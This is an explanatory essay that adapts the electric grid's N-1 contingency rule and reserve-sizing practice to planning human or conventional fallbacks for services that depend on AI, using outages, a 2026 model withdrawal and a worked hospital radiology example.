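# Using the power grid's N-1 rule to plan non-AI fallbacks for critical services

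## How grids plan for failure, and why AI raises the same question

The N-1 criterion requires an electric power grid with N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Grid operators in North America and Europe plan and run their networks by this rule. They also keep spare generating capacity running and maintain a few power plants that can restart the grid after a blackout. Hospitals, banks, utilities and government offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their work, and an AI system, like a generator, can fail without warning. How much of the grid's planning applies to AI failures is an open question.

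### Why one loss can spread

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report on a power failure that affected about 50 million people, starts from the fact that electricity can't be stored cheaply in bulk, so power plants must produce it at the instant customers use it. Batteries have eased that constraint since 2004 but haven't removed it. The grid's frequency, the rate at which its alternating current cycles, is nominally 60 cycles per second in North America. It rises when plants generate more than customers draw and falls when they generate less. Large swings can damage turbine blades, so generators disconnect to prevent damage, and each disconnection leaves the grid with less power.

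Operators also cannot steer power down a chosen line without control devices that are too expensive for general use. Current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance, so when one line disconnects, its load moves onto the neighbouring lines at once. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards the trees below it, or a protective relay (a device that disconnects equipment when it senses trouble) takes it out of service. In both cases, its load then moves onto other lines.

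On November 9, 1965, five lines were carrying power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The load on one of them passed 375 megawatts (MW), the setting of a backup relay that the operators knew little about, and the relay disconnected the line. The flow shifted to the other four lines, which all tripped within 2.5 seconds. The surge that followed blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. Thirty million people lost power, some for 13 hours.

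### The N-1 criterion

Engineers call the loss of a component, or of several through one event, a contingency. Under the N-1 criterion operators must keep the grid, at every moment, in a condition where it would survive the worst single contingency that could happen next. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European rulebook for running transmission grids, frames the criterion as a test of what remains: the elements still operating after a contingency must cope with the new situation without breaking any security limit. Written as a condition, for every contingency $c$ on the operator's list,

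$$|f_l(c)| \le F_l \quad \text{and} \quad V_i^{\min} \le V_i(c) \le V_i^{\max}$$

for every remaining line $l$ and every point $i$ in the network. Here $f_l(c)$ is the power flowing on line $l$ after the contingency, $F_l$ is the most that line may carry, and $V_i(c)$ is the voltage at point $i$. The grid must also stay stable, which means that its generators keep in step with one another and its voltage does not collapse.

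The condition does not include probability. Operators consider likelihood when they decide what belongs on the list, but once a generator is on it, the grid must be able to withstand its loss, even if the generator has run for ten years without a fault.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 MW. Together they could deliver 200 MW, but then losing either one would push the whole load onto the other, which would trip and black out the town. So the pair may carry only 100 MW in total, 50 MW each, and half the capacity the town has paid for goes unused on an ordinary day. The unused share shrinks as lines are added. With $n$ identical lines of capacity $F$, the safe total is $(n-1)F$, so five 100 MW lines may carry 400 MW, leaving a fifth of their capacity unused. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the trouble in 1965. If the five Ontario lines had shared the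 load equally, and all had tripped at 375 MW, they could safely have carried 300 MW each.

Real limits are slightly higher, because many lines have a higher rating for emergencies. If each of the town's lines could carry 120 MW for a short time, the pair could together carry 120 MW, provided operators could reduce the flow to 100 MW before the surviving line overheated.

After a grid survives the loss of one component, it is weaker, and operators must prepare it for the next loss. The operating policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could withstand the next-worst loss. A grid that cannot yet do so is in what the European regulation calls the alert state, in which every limit still holds but the available remedies would not be enough for one more listed contingency. Customers don't notice this state, and sometimes operators don't either.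 On August 10, 1996, two lightly loaded lines in the American Northwest sagged into trees and tripped. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators did not realise for the next hour that the grid was insecure, because nobody had run new studies for the changed conditions. A third line, heavily loaded, then sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 7.5 million people had lost power.

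*Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional N-1 studies calculate the steady flows after a loss but often overlook the violent swings in the seconds before the grid settles. A grid can therefore pass the test and still overload a line during those swings.

Holding the grid to N-1 is the first layer of defence. The second is reserves, which replace whatever the grid has lost. The fastest is spinning reserve, the unused capacity on generators that are already running and connected, which operators can call on within minutes. When reserves run short, operators or automatic relays begin load shedding, cutting off some demand in a planned order so that the rest can keep its supply. If the grid still collapses, the last resort is a black start, in which plants that need no outside power start themselves,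 then energise the rest of the network piece by piece.

Load shedding can stop a failure from spreading. On July 2, 1996, a line failure in Idaho spread across the western grid and cut off 2 million people. A similar disturbance began the next day, but an operator shed load by hand as the voltage around Boise started to fall, and the disturbance spread no further. Load shedding can also come too late. In 2003, automatic relays dropped more than 40% of the load of Consolidated Edison, the utility that serves New York City, but the city still lost power.

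### From voluntary rule to law

Utilities responded to the 1965 blackout by founding the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in June 1968. It published criteria and guides, which its members followed voluntarily. NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of its standards, shows that compliance stayed voluntary for decades. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never did so. In 1992 NERC's board declared that compliance should be mandatory, but it had no authority to require it. Two large blackouts in the West in 1996 led some utilities there to sign agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards.

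The blackout of August 14, 2003 took out 61,800 MW of load across eight American states and Ontario, lasted four days in some places, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. NERC's policy already required operators to run their systems so that "the most severe single contingency", meaning the loss of the generator or piece of transmission equipment whose loss would harm the grid most, would not set off a cascade. The industry therefore had the N-1 rule in writing but no means of enforcing it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found violations of existing reliability requirements and made 46 recommendations, the most important of which was that Congress make the standards mandatory. Congress did so in August 2005. From June 18, 2007, almost 42 years after the first great blackout, companies that broke the approved standards faced fines of up to $1 million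 a day.

### What it means for a service to depend on AI

A service depends on AI if losing the AI would stop it, or would slow or degrade it more than its users can tolerate. Adoption figures do not separate organisations that depend on AI in this sense from the many that use it without depending on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites one such figure, from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About three quarters of the firms already used AI, and another tenth planned to within three years. Most of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, so the share of firms using AI is very likely higher now.

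Two of Shelby's illustrations show the difference. One firm lets an AI assistant answer customers' first questions but keeps enough contact-centre staff to take over all of them. Another replaces its fixed payment-screening rules with a machine-learning model and scraps the rules. Both systems matter a great deal to their firms, but if they fail, the first firm has longer queues and the second cannot screen payments. But each round of savings at the contact centre moves the first firm closer to the second's position, and, as in a grid's alert state, customers will not notice until the assistant goes down.

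*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could damage civilisation, argues that the harm from losing AI in critical services depends on which functions are lost, for how long, and what alternatives exist. It also distinguishes between services failing under the same conditions because they share a weakness and one service's failure causing others to fail. The 1965 blackout was the second kind. Banks and hospitals that all rely on one company's model are also exposed to the first kind, even if they have no connection to one another.

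A sudden loss of this sort has already happened. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full public access did not return until July 1. The damage was small because one model had been public for only three days and the other had gone only to a small group of users, so few services could have come to depend on either. If the order had covered a model in daily use for two years, its users would have needed another way to work for up to 19 days.

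### A trustworthy system and a service that survives losing it

Most work on AI reliability concerns the AI itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) focuses on the deployed system, whose failures and operating conditions engineers must define and whose record they must document. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries for qualities to look for in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These qualities include repeatable behaviour, steady performance when conditions change, predictable ways of failing and limits on the harm a failure can do.

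All of this is worth having, but none of it would have helped a customer on June 12, when an official order took away models that had not broken down. Shelby distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Rules for trustworthy AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, concern whether a system is accurate, fair, documented and properly overseen. Rules for operational resilience assume that systems will fail and concern whether the service carries on. A firm can fully satisfy the first kind and still depend on a single outside supplier for an essential service, with no rehearsed way to manage without it. Conversely, a clinic with a mediocre AI tool and enough trained staff to do the work by hand has a quality problem but not much of a continuity problem. Grid operators have always treated these matters separately, maintaining their generators carefully while also planning for their loss.

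To maintain continuity, a service needs a non-AI fallback, which is a way to deliver it with people or conventional software, perhaps at lower volume or quality. An N-1 condition for AI could then require a critical service to stay within its impact tolerance under each contingency on its list, including the loss of its AI system. The impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption that the service's operator or regulator will accept. This condition is a proposal by analogy with the grid rule, not an established standard.

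Several writers have come close to this idea. Shelby comes closest in substance, though without using the grid's term, arguing that firms should set tolerances for running without the AI, rehearse the switch, and treat a fallback that exists only on paper as "fictional". Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) do use the term in *Assured Autonomy*. They present the grid's contingency standards as a model for AI-run operations and want fallback to be "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". But their main concern is an AI that keeps a grid or a supply chain safe through outages and surges in demand, and the fallback they describe may be the same system working under tighter limits rather than a way to run the service without AI. Perez, starting from the law on halting dangerous systems, proposes AI-independent fallbacks in case an attempt to stop one fails. Such fallbacks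 should also make it easier to order a stop, since an official who knows that a hospital can cope without the system will hesitate less.

Services can have more time to respond to a failure than grids do. A grid has seconds to restore its balance, whereas a bank can often let applications queue for an afternoon. But an AI failure can be harder to notice. When a power line trips, it is plainly out of service, and its load moves elsewhere automatically. An AI system can fail silently, giving wrong answers on time, so that nothing prompts anyone to switch to the fallback. Someone has to decide beforehand how many wrong answers count as losing the system, and keep checking its answers against that limit.

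## Listing the failures a service must survive

Holding a service to the N-1 criterion starts with a list of the failures it must survive. Grid planners in North America share such a list in NERC's mandatory standard TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. It specifies the kinds of event planners must study every year and the condition the grid must be in afterwards. The current version took effect in July 2023.

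### What grid planners must study

The standard has eight categories of event, P0 to P7. In all of them, the grid must stay stable and failures must not cascade. The categories differ mainly in which customers may lose power. If a fault takes out the only line to a village, the village unavoidably loses power, and NERC accepts that in every category except P0, where nothing has failed. The standard restricts cutting off other customers, usually by load shedding, to bring the rest of the grid back within its limits.

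| Category | What the grid loses | May planners cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar component | No, with a small exception |
| P2 | A line section that opens without a fault, or whatever disconnects when a fault occurs inside a circuit breaker or on a busbar (the conductor where several lines meet) | For an opened line section, as in P1; otherwise as in P4 |
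| P3 | A generator and then, after operators have adjusted the grid, one more component | No, with the same small exception |
| P4 | Everything that disconnects when a breaker sticks while clearing a fault | At 300 kilovolts and below; at higher voltages only if the breaker joins two busbars |
| P5 | Everything that disconnects when part of the protection system fails to act on a fault | At 300 kilovolts and below |
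| P6 | A line, transformer or similar component and then, after adjustments, another | Yes |
| P7 | Two neighbouring lines on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current line | Yes |

The exception covers at most 75 MW for an American company. Planners who want to rely on it in the next few years must first hold open meetings and tell the people affected how many customers would lose power, how often and for how long.

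Category P4 shows why the list consists of events and not just components. Suppose lightning strikes a line. The breakers at its two ends should open and isolate it. If one of them sticks, breakers further away have to open instead, and they disconnect healthy equipment along with the damaged line. One fault then removes several components from the grid, and planners must simulate losing all of them together. Losing two lines on the same towers counts as one event for a similar reason, unless they share the towers for a mile or less.

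In P5, a protection device fails to act during a fault. A broken relay may go unnoticed until a fault occurs, because a working relay also does nothing on an ordinary day. NERC therefore makes planners study faults in which a relay, communications link, battery supply or control circuit with no duplicate fails to work. Planners may leave out the link or the battery if a control centre monitors it and would receive an alarm, but they must still include a relay that has no duplicate.

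Extreme events go beyond P7. Examples are the loss of a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations, a hurricane, a successful cyber attack, or the shutdown of several nuclear plants because of a flaw in their shared design. Planners must study the worst of these events. If one would cause a cascade, they must also evaluate ways to make it less likely or less damaging, but the grid doesn't have to survive it. An organisation that depends on AI could divide its own list of failures in the same way, so that it can plan for catastrophes without promising to keep operating through them.

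### An invented imaging service

Suppose a hospital department receives 1,000 scans a day, of which 300 are urgent. Ten radiologists read them with an AI system that marks suspicious areas and drafts reports for them to check and sign. Each radiologist reads 100 scans a day with the AI and 50 without it. The scanners, the image archive and the hospital network have separate emergency plans, so this example covers only the radiologists and the AI.

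On a normal day, the department can read exactly the number of scans it needs to, 10 × 100 = 1,000. If one radiologist is ill, the other nine can read 900, a loss of 100. If the AI fails, all ten radiologists can still work, but they can read only 10 × 50 = 500, a loss of 500. Losing the AI is therefore the most severe single contingency, even though the AI never signs a report. A department that planned only for a radiologist's absence would be prepared for a fifth of that loss.

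The 500 remaining readings cover the 300 urgent scans and 200 of the 700 routine ones. On some days a radiologist will already be away when the AI fails, which leaves 9 × 50 = 450 readings. This resembles category P3, in which planners may not shed load after losing a generator and then another component. NERC is probably strict about this case because generators are often out of service, and radiologists are often away too.

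The hospital's capacity falls by 500 scans a day however it loses the AI, but the length of the loss and the amount of warning vary. After an hour the department has a small backlog, and after 19 days it has 9,500 unread scans.

### When the provider goes down

Most losses will be short outages at the company that runs the AI. On November 16, 2026, a fault affected Anthropic's Claude models for 73 minutes, both in the company's own apps and through the API that other companies' software uses to call the models. Three days earlier, Anthropic had spent about two and a half hours dealing with a wider fault (Anthropic 2026). Scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and some never ran.

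Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute considers substandard for business software. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% on its status page for the 90 days to June 10, or about 18 hours of disruption, and 99.46% by August 26, or about 12 hours. Other suppliers look broadly similar. In *I Tracked AI Service Outages for a Month. Here's What I Found*, Ripper (2026) measured 99.69% for Claude, 99.53% for Google's Gemini and 99.22% for OpenAI over a month in February and March 2026. Those figures come from a small monitoring site and rest on 14 incidents in all, too few to rank the companies.

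Uptime figures also depend heavily on what counts as down. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude*, a comparison by a monitoring company, treats a service as down whenever its provider has any incident open, however minor. By that measure, ChatGPT was up for 73.41% of a 90-day period and Claude for 79.85%. But one of Anthropic's incidents in November stayed open for more than two days because some people couldn't sign in to an iPhone app with their Apple accounts. That problem wouldn't have delayed any scans. A hospital needs to know how often the function it uses has failed, and may have to measure that itself.

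The official percentages can also leave out the longest losses. The 90 days to August 26 included all of the government-ordered withdrawal in June, but the API's figure was still 99.46% because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer who needed Fable 5, the more widely available of the two withdrawn models, went without it for 19 of the 78 days since its release, about a quarter of the time.

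Under the N-1 criterion, a hospital must plan for a provider outage whether the provider's uptime is 99% or 99.9%, so uptime figures are mainly useful for estimating how often staff will need the fallback.

Someone also has to notice the outage. On August 14 an invalid security certificate kept users from reaching Anthropic's status page for about three hours. The company's log shows no model outage during those hours, but if there had been one, customers who relied on the page would have had no warning, like a grid with a dead relay. Running a simple check of one's own takes little effort. On the evening of the June withdrawal, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute, and it recorded the cut-off to within about a minute.

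### The outages of November 2026

An AI system can also be useless while running perfectly if something it depends on fails. Microsoft 365, an online office suite, broke down on November 12, 2026. For more than 24 hours, Claude's tools for reading Microsoft 365 mail and calendars returned errors for many requests, although nothing was wrong with Claude itself.

That breakdown began a run of outages in the United States. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, lists a halt to all departing flights, failures at Apple, United Airlines and several banks, and the loss of an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence that AI was responsible varies considerably from one outage to another, although the headline attributes them to AI.

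The two largest failures have no known link to AI. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda traces the Microsoft failure to a fault that engineers introduced during a network upgrade and that a later change exposed. Microsoft has said that AI agents were not involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures for over four hours on November 13 after a contractor replaced a router, which began flooding the other routers in the air traffic system. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days earlier, but officials did not connect it to the failure.

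The case for AI's involvement is stronger for the bank outages, though its role was indirect. AI models now find software security flaws much faster than people did, so technical staff rush to install patches before attackers find the same flaws, and some patches break the systems they are meant to protect. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches had contributed to both the bank outages and the NSA's. Bank of America had by then hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

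Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) disputes this account. It finds that the story of bank executives and the NSA blaming AI-driven patches came from three anonymous sources in one newspaper, and that the official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the FAA contradict it. But six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent glitches on real-time patching against AI threats (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The link is therefore fairly well supported for Bank of America, disputed for JPMorgan and the NSA, and absent for Microsoft and the FAA.

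These cases belong on the list as cloud and network failures, because no organisation in them stopped working after losing an AI system it depended on. AI has probably made such failures more frequent by increasing the number of hurried changes. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that as a technology chief he waited to see whether a patch broke anything for others before he installed it. He thinks companies can no longer wait that long, with Microsoft alone fixing nearly 1,100 flaws in a month.

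The same pressure can force an organisation to shut down a working system. In November, Goldstein notes, the NSA told organisations to immediately patch newly discovered flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites or go offline. Attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. If the hospital's radiologists reached their AI through a website with such a flaw, and nobody could patch it that afternoon, the safe course would be to take the site offline and read scans at half speed without the AI.

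### Withdrawals, bans and changed models

The government order of June 12, 2026 gave customers almost no time to prepare. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Willison's script got its first refusal less than five hours later, at 9:59 p.m. The order, a letter sent only to Anthropic, required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented, so a planner who listed only failures that had happened before would have missed it.

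In Anthropic's apps, sessions using Fable 5 ended with an error, and new sessions ran on the user's chosen default model or on Opus 4.8, an older model. Software that called Fable 5 through the API received errors until someone changed it to call a different model, 9to5Mac reported. The interruption lasted until that change was made for API customers who could use another model, and 19 days for those who couldn't.

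The US government's concern about powerful models affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

A ban on a supplier can come with more notice. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, but let it keep updating existing customers' copies until September 29, which gave those customers about three months to find a replacement. But such a ban has no end date, so a fallback that staff can sustain for three weeks can only give the service more time to find another supplier.

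Even a model that comes back may have changed. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests instead, and users receive a notice. A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that within a week of the model's return, Anthropic was also preparing to move it from ordinary subscriptions to paid credits, but postponed the change to July 12 after complaints. Suppliers also retire old models, usually with notice.

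Grid planners may reuse a study for up to five years if nothing material has changed in the part of the grid it covers. For an AI service, a new model version or a new filter in front of the existing model should count as a material change.

### Deciding that a model has failed

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. The service stayed up, so no measure of uptime would have revealed this silent failure. According to Anthropic, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and the company's routine tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

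Shelby recommends that firms test their models on cases with known answers, watch for drift (gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs), and decide in advance how large an error rate counts as failure. In the imaging service, the known cases could be old scans for which a biopsy or later visit has settled the diagnosis. The hospital would mix them into the day's work without marking them as tests and compare the AI's answers with the known diagnoses. No radiologist would have to read them, so the test would use none of the department's capacity.

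Suppose the AI normally gets 5% of such scans wrong and the hospital decides that 10% is intolerable. It runs $n$ test scans and raises an alarm if the AI gets $k$ or more of them wrong. If the true error rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

With 100 test scans a day and an alarm at 10 errors, an AI with its normal 5% error rate sets off a false alarm on about 3% of days, or about ten times a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm goes off only 55% of the time, so the test would often miss the failure on its first day. With 400 scans and an alarm at 30 errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2% and the chance of detecting the doubled error rate rises to 96%.

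The hospital could lose 500 readings each time a false alarm made it switch to the fallback for a day. It would do better to test the AI on 400 new scans after any alarm and switch only if the AI fails again. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once in seven years, and the double test would still catch the bad AI 93% of the time.

Tests on known cases can miss failures caused by a change in the people a model serves, because the cases come from the past. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new market. Its credit-scoring model hasn't changed and answers every application promptly, but its scores are increasingly wrong for the new customers. The old test cases would still produce good results, so to catch the problem the lender has to compare its current applicants with those it used to validate the model.

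The imaging service could watch the share of scans that the AI marks as suspicious. If the usual share is 12% and the service reads 1,000 scans a day, chance alone should keep the daily figure between about 9% and 15% nearly every day. A week at 6% would mean something had changed. The cause might be the AI, a new scanner or a different mix of patients, so after a drift alarm, radiologists should reread a sample of recent scans without seeing the AI's marks. The service can then use the number of AI errors they find to decide whether the AI has failed.

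Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when a firm uses a model through an outside interface, because the firm can't see inside the model and the supplier may change the version without notice. These limits seriously hinder diagnosing a fault but are less of an obstacle to detecting one, because the firm can still compare the model's outputs with known answers.

Setting the threshold beforehand matters because switching to the fallback will leave half the day's scans unread, and a manager choosing a limit that morning will be tempted to accept the error rate. If the limit is already in writing, an AI that fails the test counts as lost, just as if it had gone offline.

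A silent failure also leaves more work behind than an outage. If the hospital tests once a day, a faulty AI may have processed up to 1,000 scans before anyone knows. Radiologists signed the report on every scan, but they relied on the AI to work at twice their unaided pace. Rereading 1,000 scans without it would take the whole department two days, during which it could read nothing new. Testing every few hours would leave far fewer scans to reread.

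### Finding and ranking the dependencies

An organisation can list these failures only for the AI it knows it has. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find any internal tools, sales platforms or customer workflows that called the withdrawn models, which suggests that many didn't have a list. Shelby wants firms to make one in advance, recording every AI component that each important service relies on, whether the firm built it, bought it inside another product, or calls it from an outside supplier. These lists are often incomplete because a vendor adds AI to an existing product, or a team adds it to a workflow, without telling the people who keep the list.

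Shelby then sorts each component into one of four tiers, based on how badly its failure would damage the service and how easily the firm could do without it. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable time and effort. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a slower or simpler method, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative.

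| Tier | Importance to the service | Alternative | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, seek assurances from the supplier, plan an exit, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model or a non-AI method | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | None | Monitor it, and make sure no critical service comes to rely on it |
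| 4 | Low | Easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

The imaging AI belongs in Tier 2 if reading 500 scans a day stays within the hospital's impact tolerance for as long as the AI is unavailable. It almost certainly would for an afternoon, but it might not for 19 days, in which case the AI would belong in Tier 1.

The matrix gives each component a single place, but whether a component is replaceable depends on what has gone wrong. In June, a company that used Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 if the older model was good enough. On November 13, switching would have been little help because the fault affected Anthropic's API and apps together. Classifying each component separately for each failure would take more work, but it would show which alternatives still work in each case.

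Shelby partly allows for this by having firms assess each supplier as well as each component. A hospital might use one company's model to draft imaging reports, book appointments and write discharge letters. Booking and letters may each look unimportant on the map, but an outage at the supplier would stop both and slow the radiologists to half speed on the same day. The outage therefore needs its own entry on the list, just as grid planners have an entry for losing two lines on the same towers.

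## Sizing the reserve that takes over

Once planners know how much capacity each failure would remove, they have to decide how much to keep spare and how quickly it must be available. Grid operators use several kinds of reserve in succession because sources that respond within seconds often can't run for hours, and many that can run for hours take too long to start.

### After a generator trips

When a 1,000 MW generator disconnects without warning, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. For the first moments, the missing energy comes from the heavy spinning rotors of the other generators. The rotors slow down as they give up energy, so the grid's frequency falls. Engineers call the rotors' resistance to a sudden change of speed inertia. It slows the fall in frequency enough for other equipment to respond, but it can't replace the lost generator.

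Governors, the automatic speed controls on power plants, then sense the lower frequency and raise output. This response typically takes about 30 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The response stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly below its target, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe.

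Spinning reserve and other fast sources bring the frequency back to normal. A control-room computer measures the imbalance every 4 to 10 seconds and sends new instructions to plants with spare capacity, while operators call on others by hand. European operators have 15 minutes to restore the frequency. As this power arrives, the governors ease off and become available for another failure. Slower plants can then start up and take over from the ones that responded first.

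Small imbalances constantly test the fast reserves. In 2025 the frequency in continental Europe was outside its standard range for 13,922 minutes, or nearly 3% of the year. By contrast, a hospital's staff might use their fallback only a few times a year.

### The North American rule

NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, numbered BAL-002-3, applies to balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply to demand in each area, and to groups of them that share reserves. A balancing authority must identify its most severe single contingency and prepare reserve at least that large. If $L_c$ is the capacity lost in contingency $c$, the reserve $R$ must satisfy

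$$R \ge \max_c L_c.$$

After a large loss, the authority has 15 minutes to recover and then up to 90 more to rebuild its reserve. *Disturbance Control Standard* (2017), the order in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the previous version of the rule, lists both periods. To recover, the authority must return its power exchange with its neighbours to the planned amount, corrected for frequency. If it was already short before the loss, it only has to return to its level at that time.

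A single failure can remove more power than the loss of the largest generator. If two 500 MW generators connect to the grid through one transformer, losing the transformer removes 1,000 MW, more than losing an 800 MW generator elsewhere. NERC told FERC that an authority must therefore include single points of failure when it searches for its worst contingency.

The 15-minute requirement does not cover events that exceed the most severe single contingency of the authority or group concerned. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) counts 90 such events between 2006 and 2011. It describes them as rare and leaves them to other standards, because a fixed deadline was considered too simple for failures that affect so many parts of the grid. An authority in an energy emergency can also be exempt if it has used up its reserve, but it must tell the regional coordinator and supply a recovery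 plan with a target time.

The western states used to have a stricter rule. According to WECC, the regional reliability body, reserve had to equal the largest single loss or 3% of load plus 3% of generation, whichever was greater. An area with 10,000 MW of load and 10,000 MW of generation would have needed 600 MW of reserve even if its largest generator produced only 400 MW. WECC (2025) acknowledged that this required most western authorities to hold more reserve than the continent-wide rule did. The western rule ended in July 2026, according to Western Power Pool's *RSP Operations*.

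### Europe's reference incident

Continental Europe sizes its fastest automatic reserve for the whole interconnected grid. The European grid regulation on EUR-Lex sets a reference incident of 3,000 MW, which this reserve must cover. In a large disturbance, half of the reserve must respond within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. Each country's grid operators provide a share based on how much electricity their area produces and uses, so an operator with a tenth of the total would hold 300 MW.

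The figure represents the loss of two nuclear units, according to the EU energy regulator ACER in ENTSO-E's *35rd System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC) Minutes* (2025). Continental Europe therefore holds more reserve than a strict N-1 rule would require. The Nordic countries and Ireland, which run separate grids, size their reserves to the largest single loss.

Since December 2025 the continental operators have also had to check whether 3,000 MW is enough. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, describes the method. The operators simulate at least 200 years of operation minute by minute, with random outages and the frequency swings that electricity trading causes. If the reserve falls short more than once in 20 years on average, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. ACER told the committee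 that the method was meant only ever to increase the old figure.

Committee members worried about losses that build up over several minutes, as when a large wind farm shuts down in stages. The chair left that problem to a future revision of the regulation.

The hospital could do a similar calculation for days when several things go wrong. If each of the ten radiologists is absent on 5% of days, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is away when the AI fails is

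$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A plan that assumes full attendance would fall short in about two AI failures out of five. The chance that two or more people are away is about 9%.

A reserve big enough to cover the largest loss may still be the wrong kind. Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the grid had enough reserve to cover a loss of 2,000 MW, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. But generators were disconnecting because the voltage had risen too high, and extra power doesn't correct that. ENTSO-E (2026) found that automatic load shedding also operated in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because it doesn't correct high voltage either. Similarly, extra radiologists wouldn't help if the fault that disabled the AI also kept them from opening the scans.

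### Borrowing reserve and cutting demand

Neighbouring grid operators can save money by sharing reserves. Suppose the largest possible loss for each of three operators is a 600 MW generator. Separately, they need 1,800 MW of reserve in total. If they form a group and only one of the generators is likely to fail at a time, they need only 600 MW, or 200 MW each. WECC's *Overview of RSG Program and Operations* (2024) describes such a group of 33 balancing authorities, which can call on one another when their own reserve doesn't fully cover a loss.

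The saving depends on the generators failing separately. If all three burn gas from one pipeline, the group's most severe single contingency could be 1,800 MW, and sharing would save nothing.

In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, the European regulation lets an operator use a sharing agreement to reduce its reserve for restoring frequency by at most 30% of the largest loss that reserve has to cover. The operator must also be able to cope if the other party is already using the shared reserve.

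An operator can also balance the grid by reducing demand. Some customers, such as factories, agree in advance to use less power when asked, usually for a payment. NERC lets operators count these reductions as reserve. Load shedding, by contrast, cuts off customers who have made no such agreement. Utilities divide their networks into blocks and decide beforehand which to disconnect first. Relays can drop the blocks in that order as the frequency falls. In a slower emergency, operators can rotate the cuts so that no district goes without power for too long.

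### The same layers in a service

A service that loses its AI can use a similar sequence, though most services have minutes or hours where a grid has seconds.

| On the grid | In a service that uses AI | In the imaging department |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Time that work can safely wait | Days for most routine scans, very little for urgent ones |
| Automatic response | Conventional software already running in parallel | A worklist sorted by the urgency that the referring doctor marked |
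| Spinning reserve | Staff at work who can take on more | Overtime, worth 100 scans a day |
| Slower reserve | Staff on call | Four radiologists, worth 200 scans a day |
| Load shedding | A published order in which to postpone work | 200 routine scans a day |

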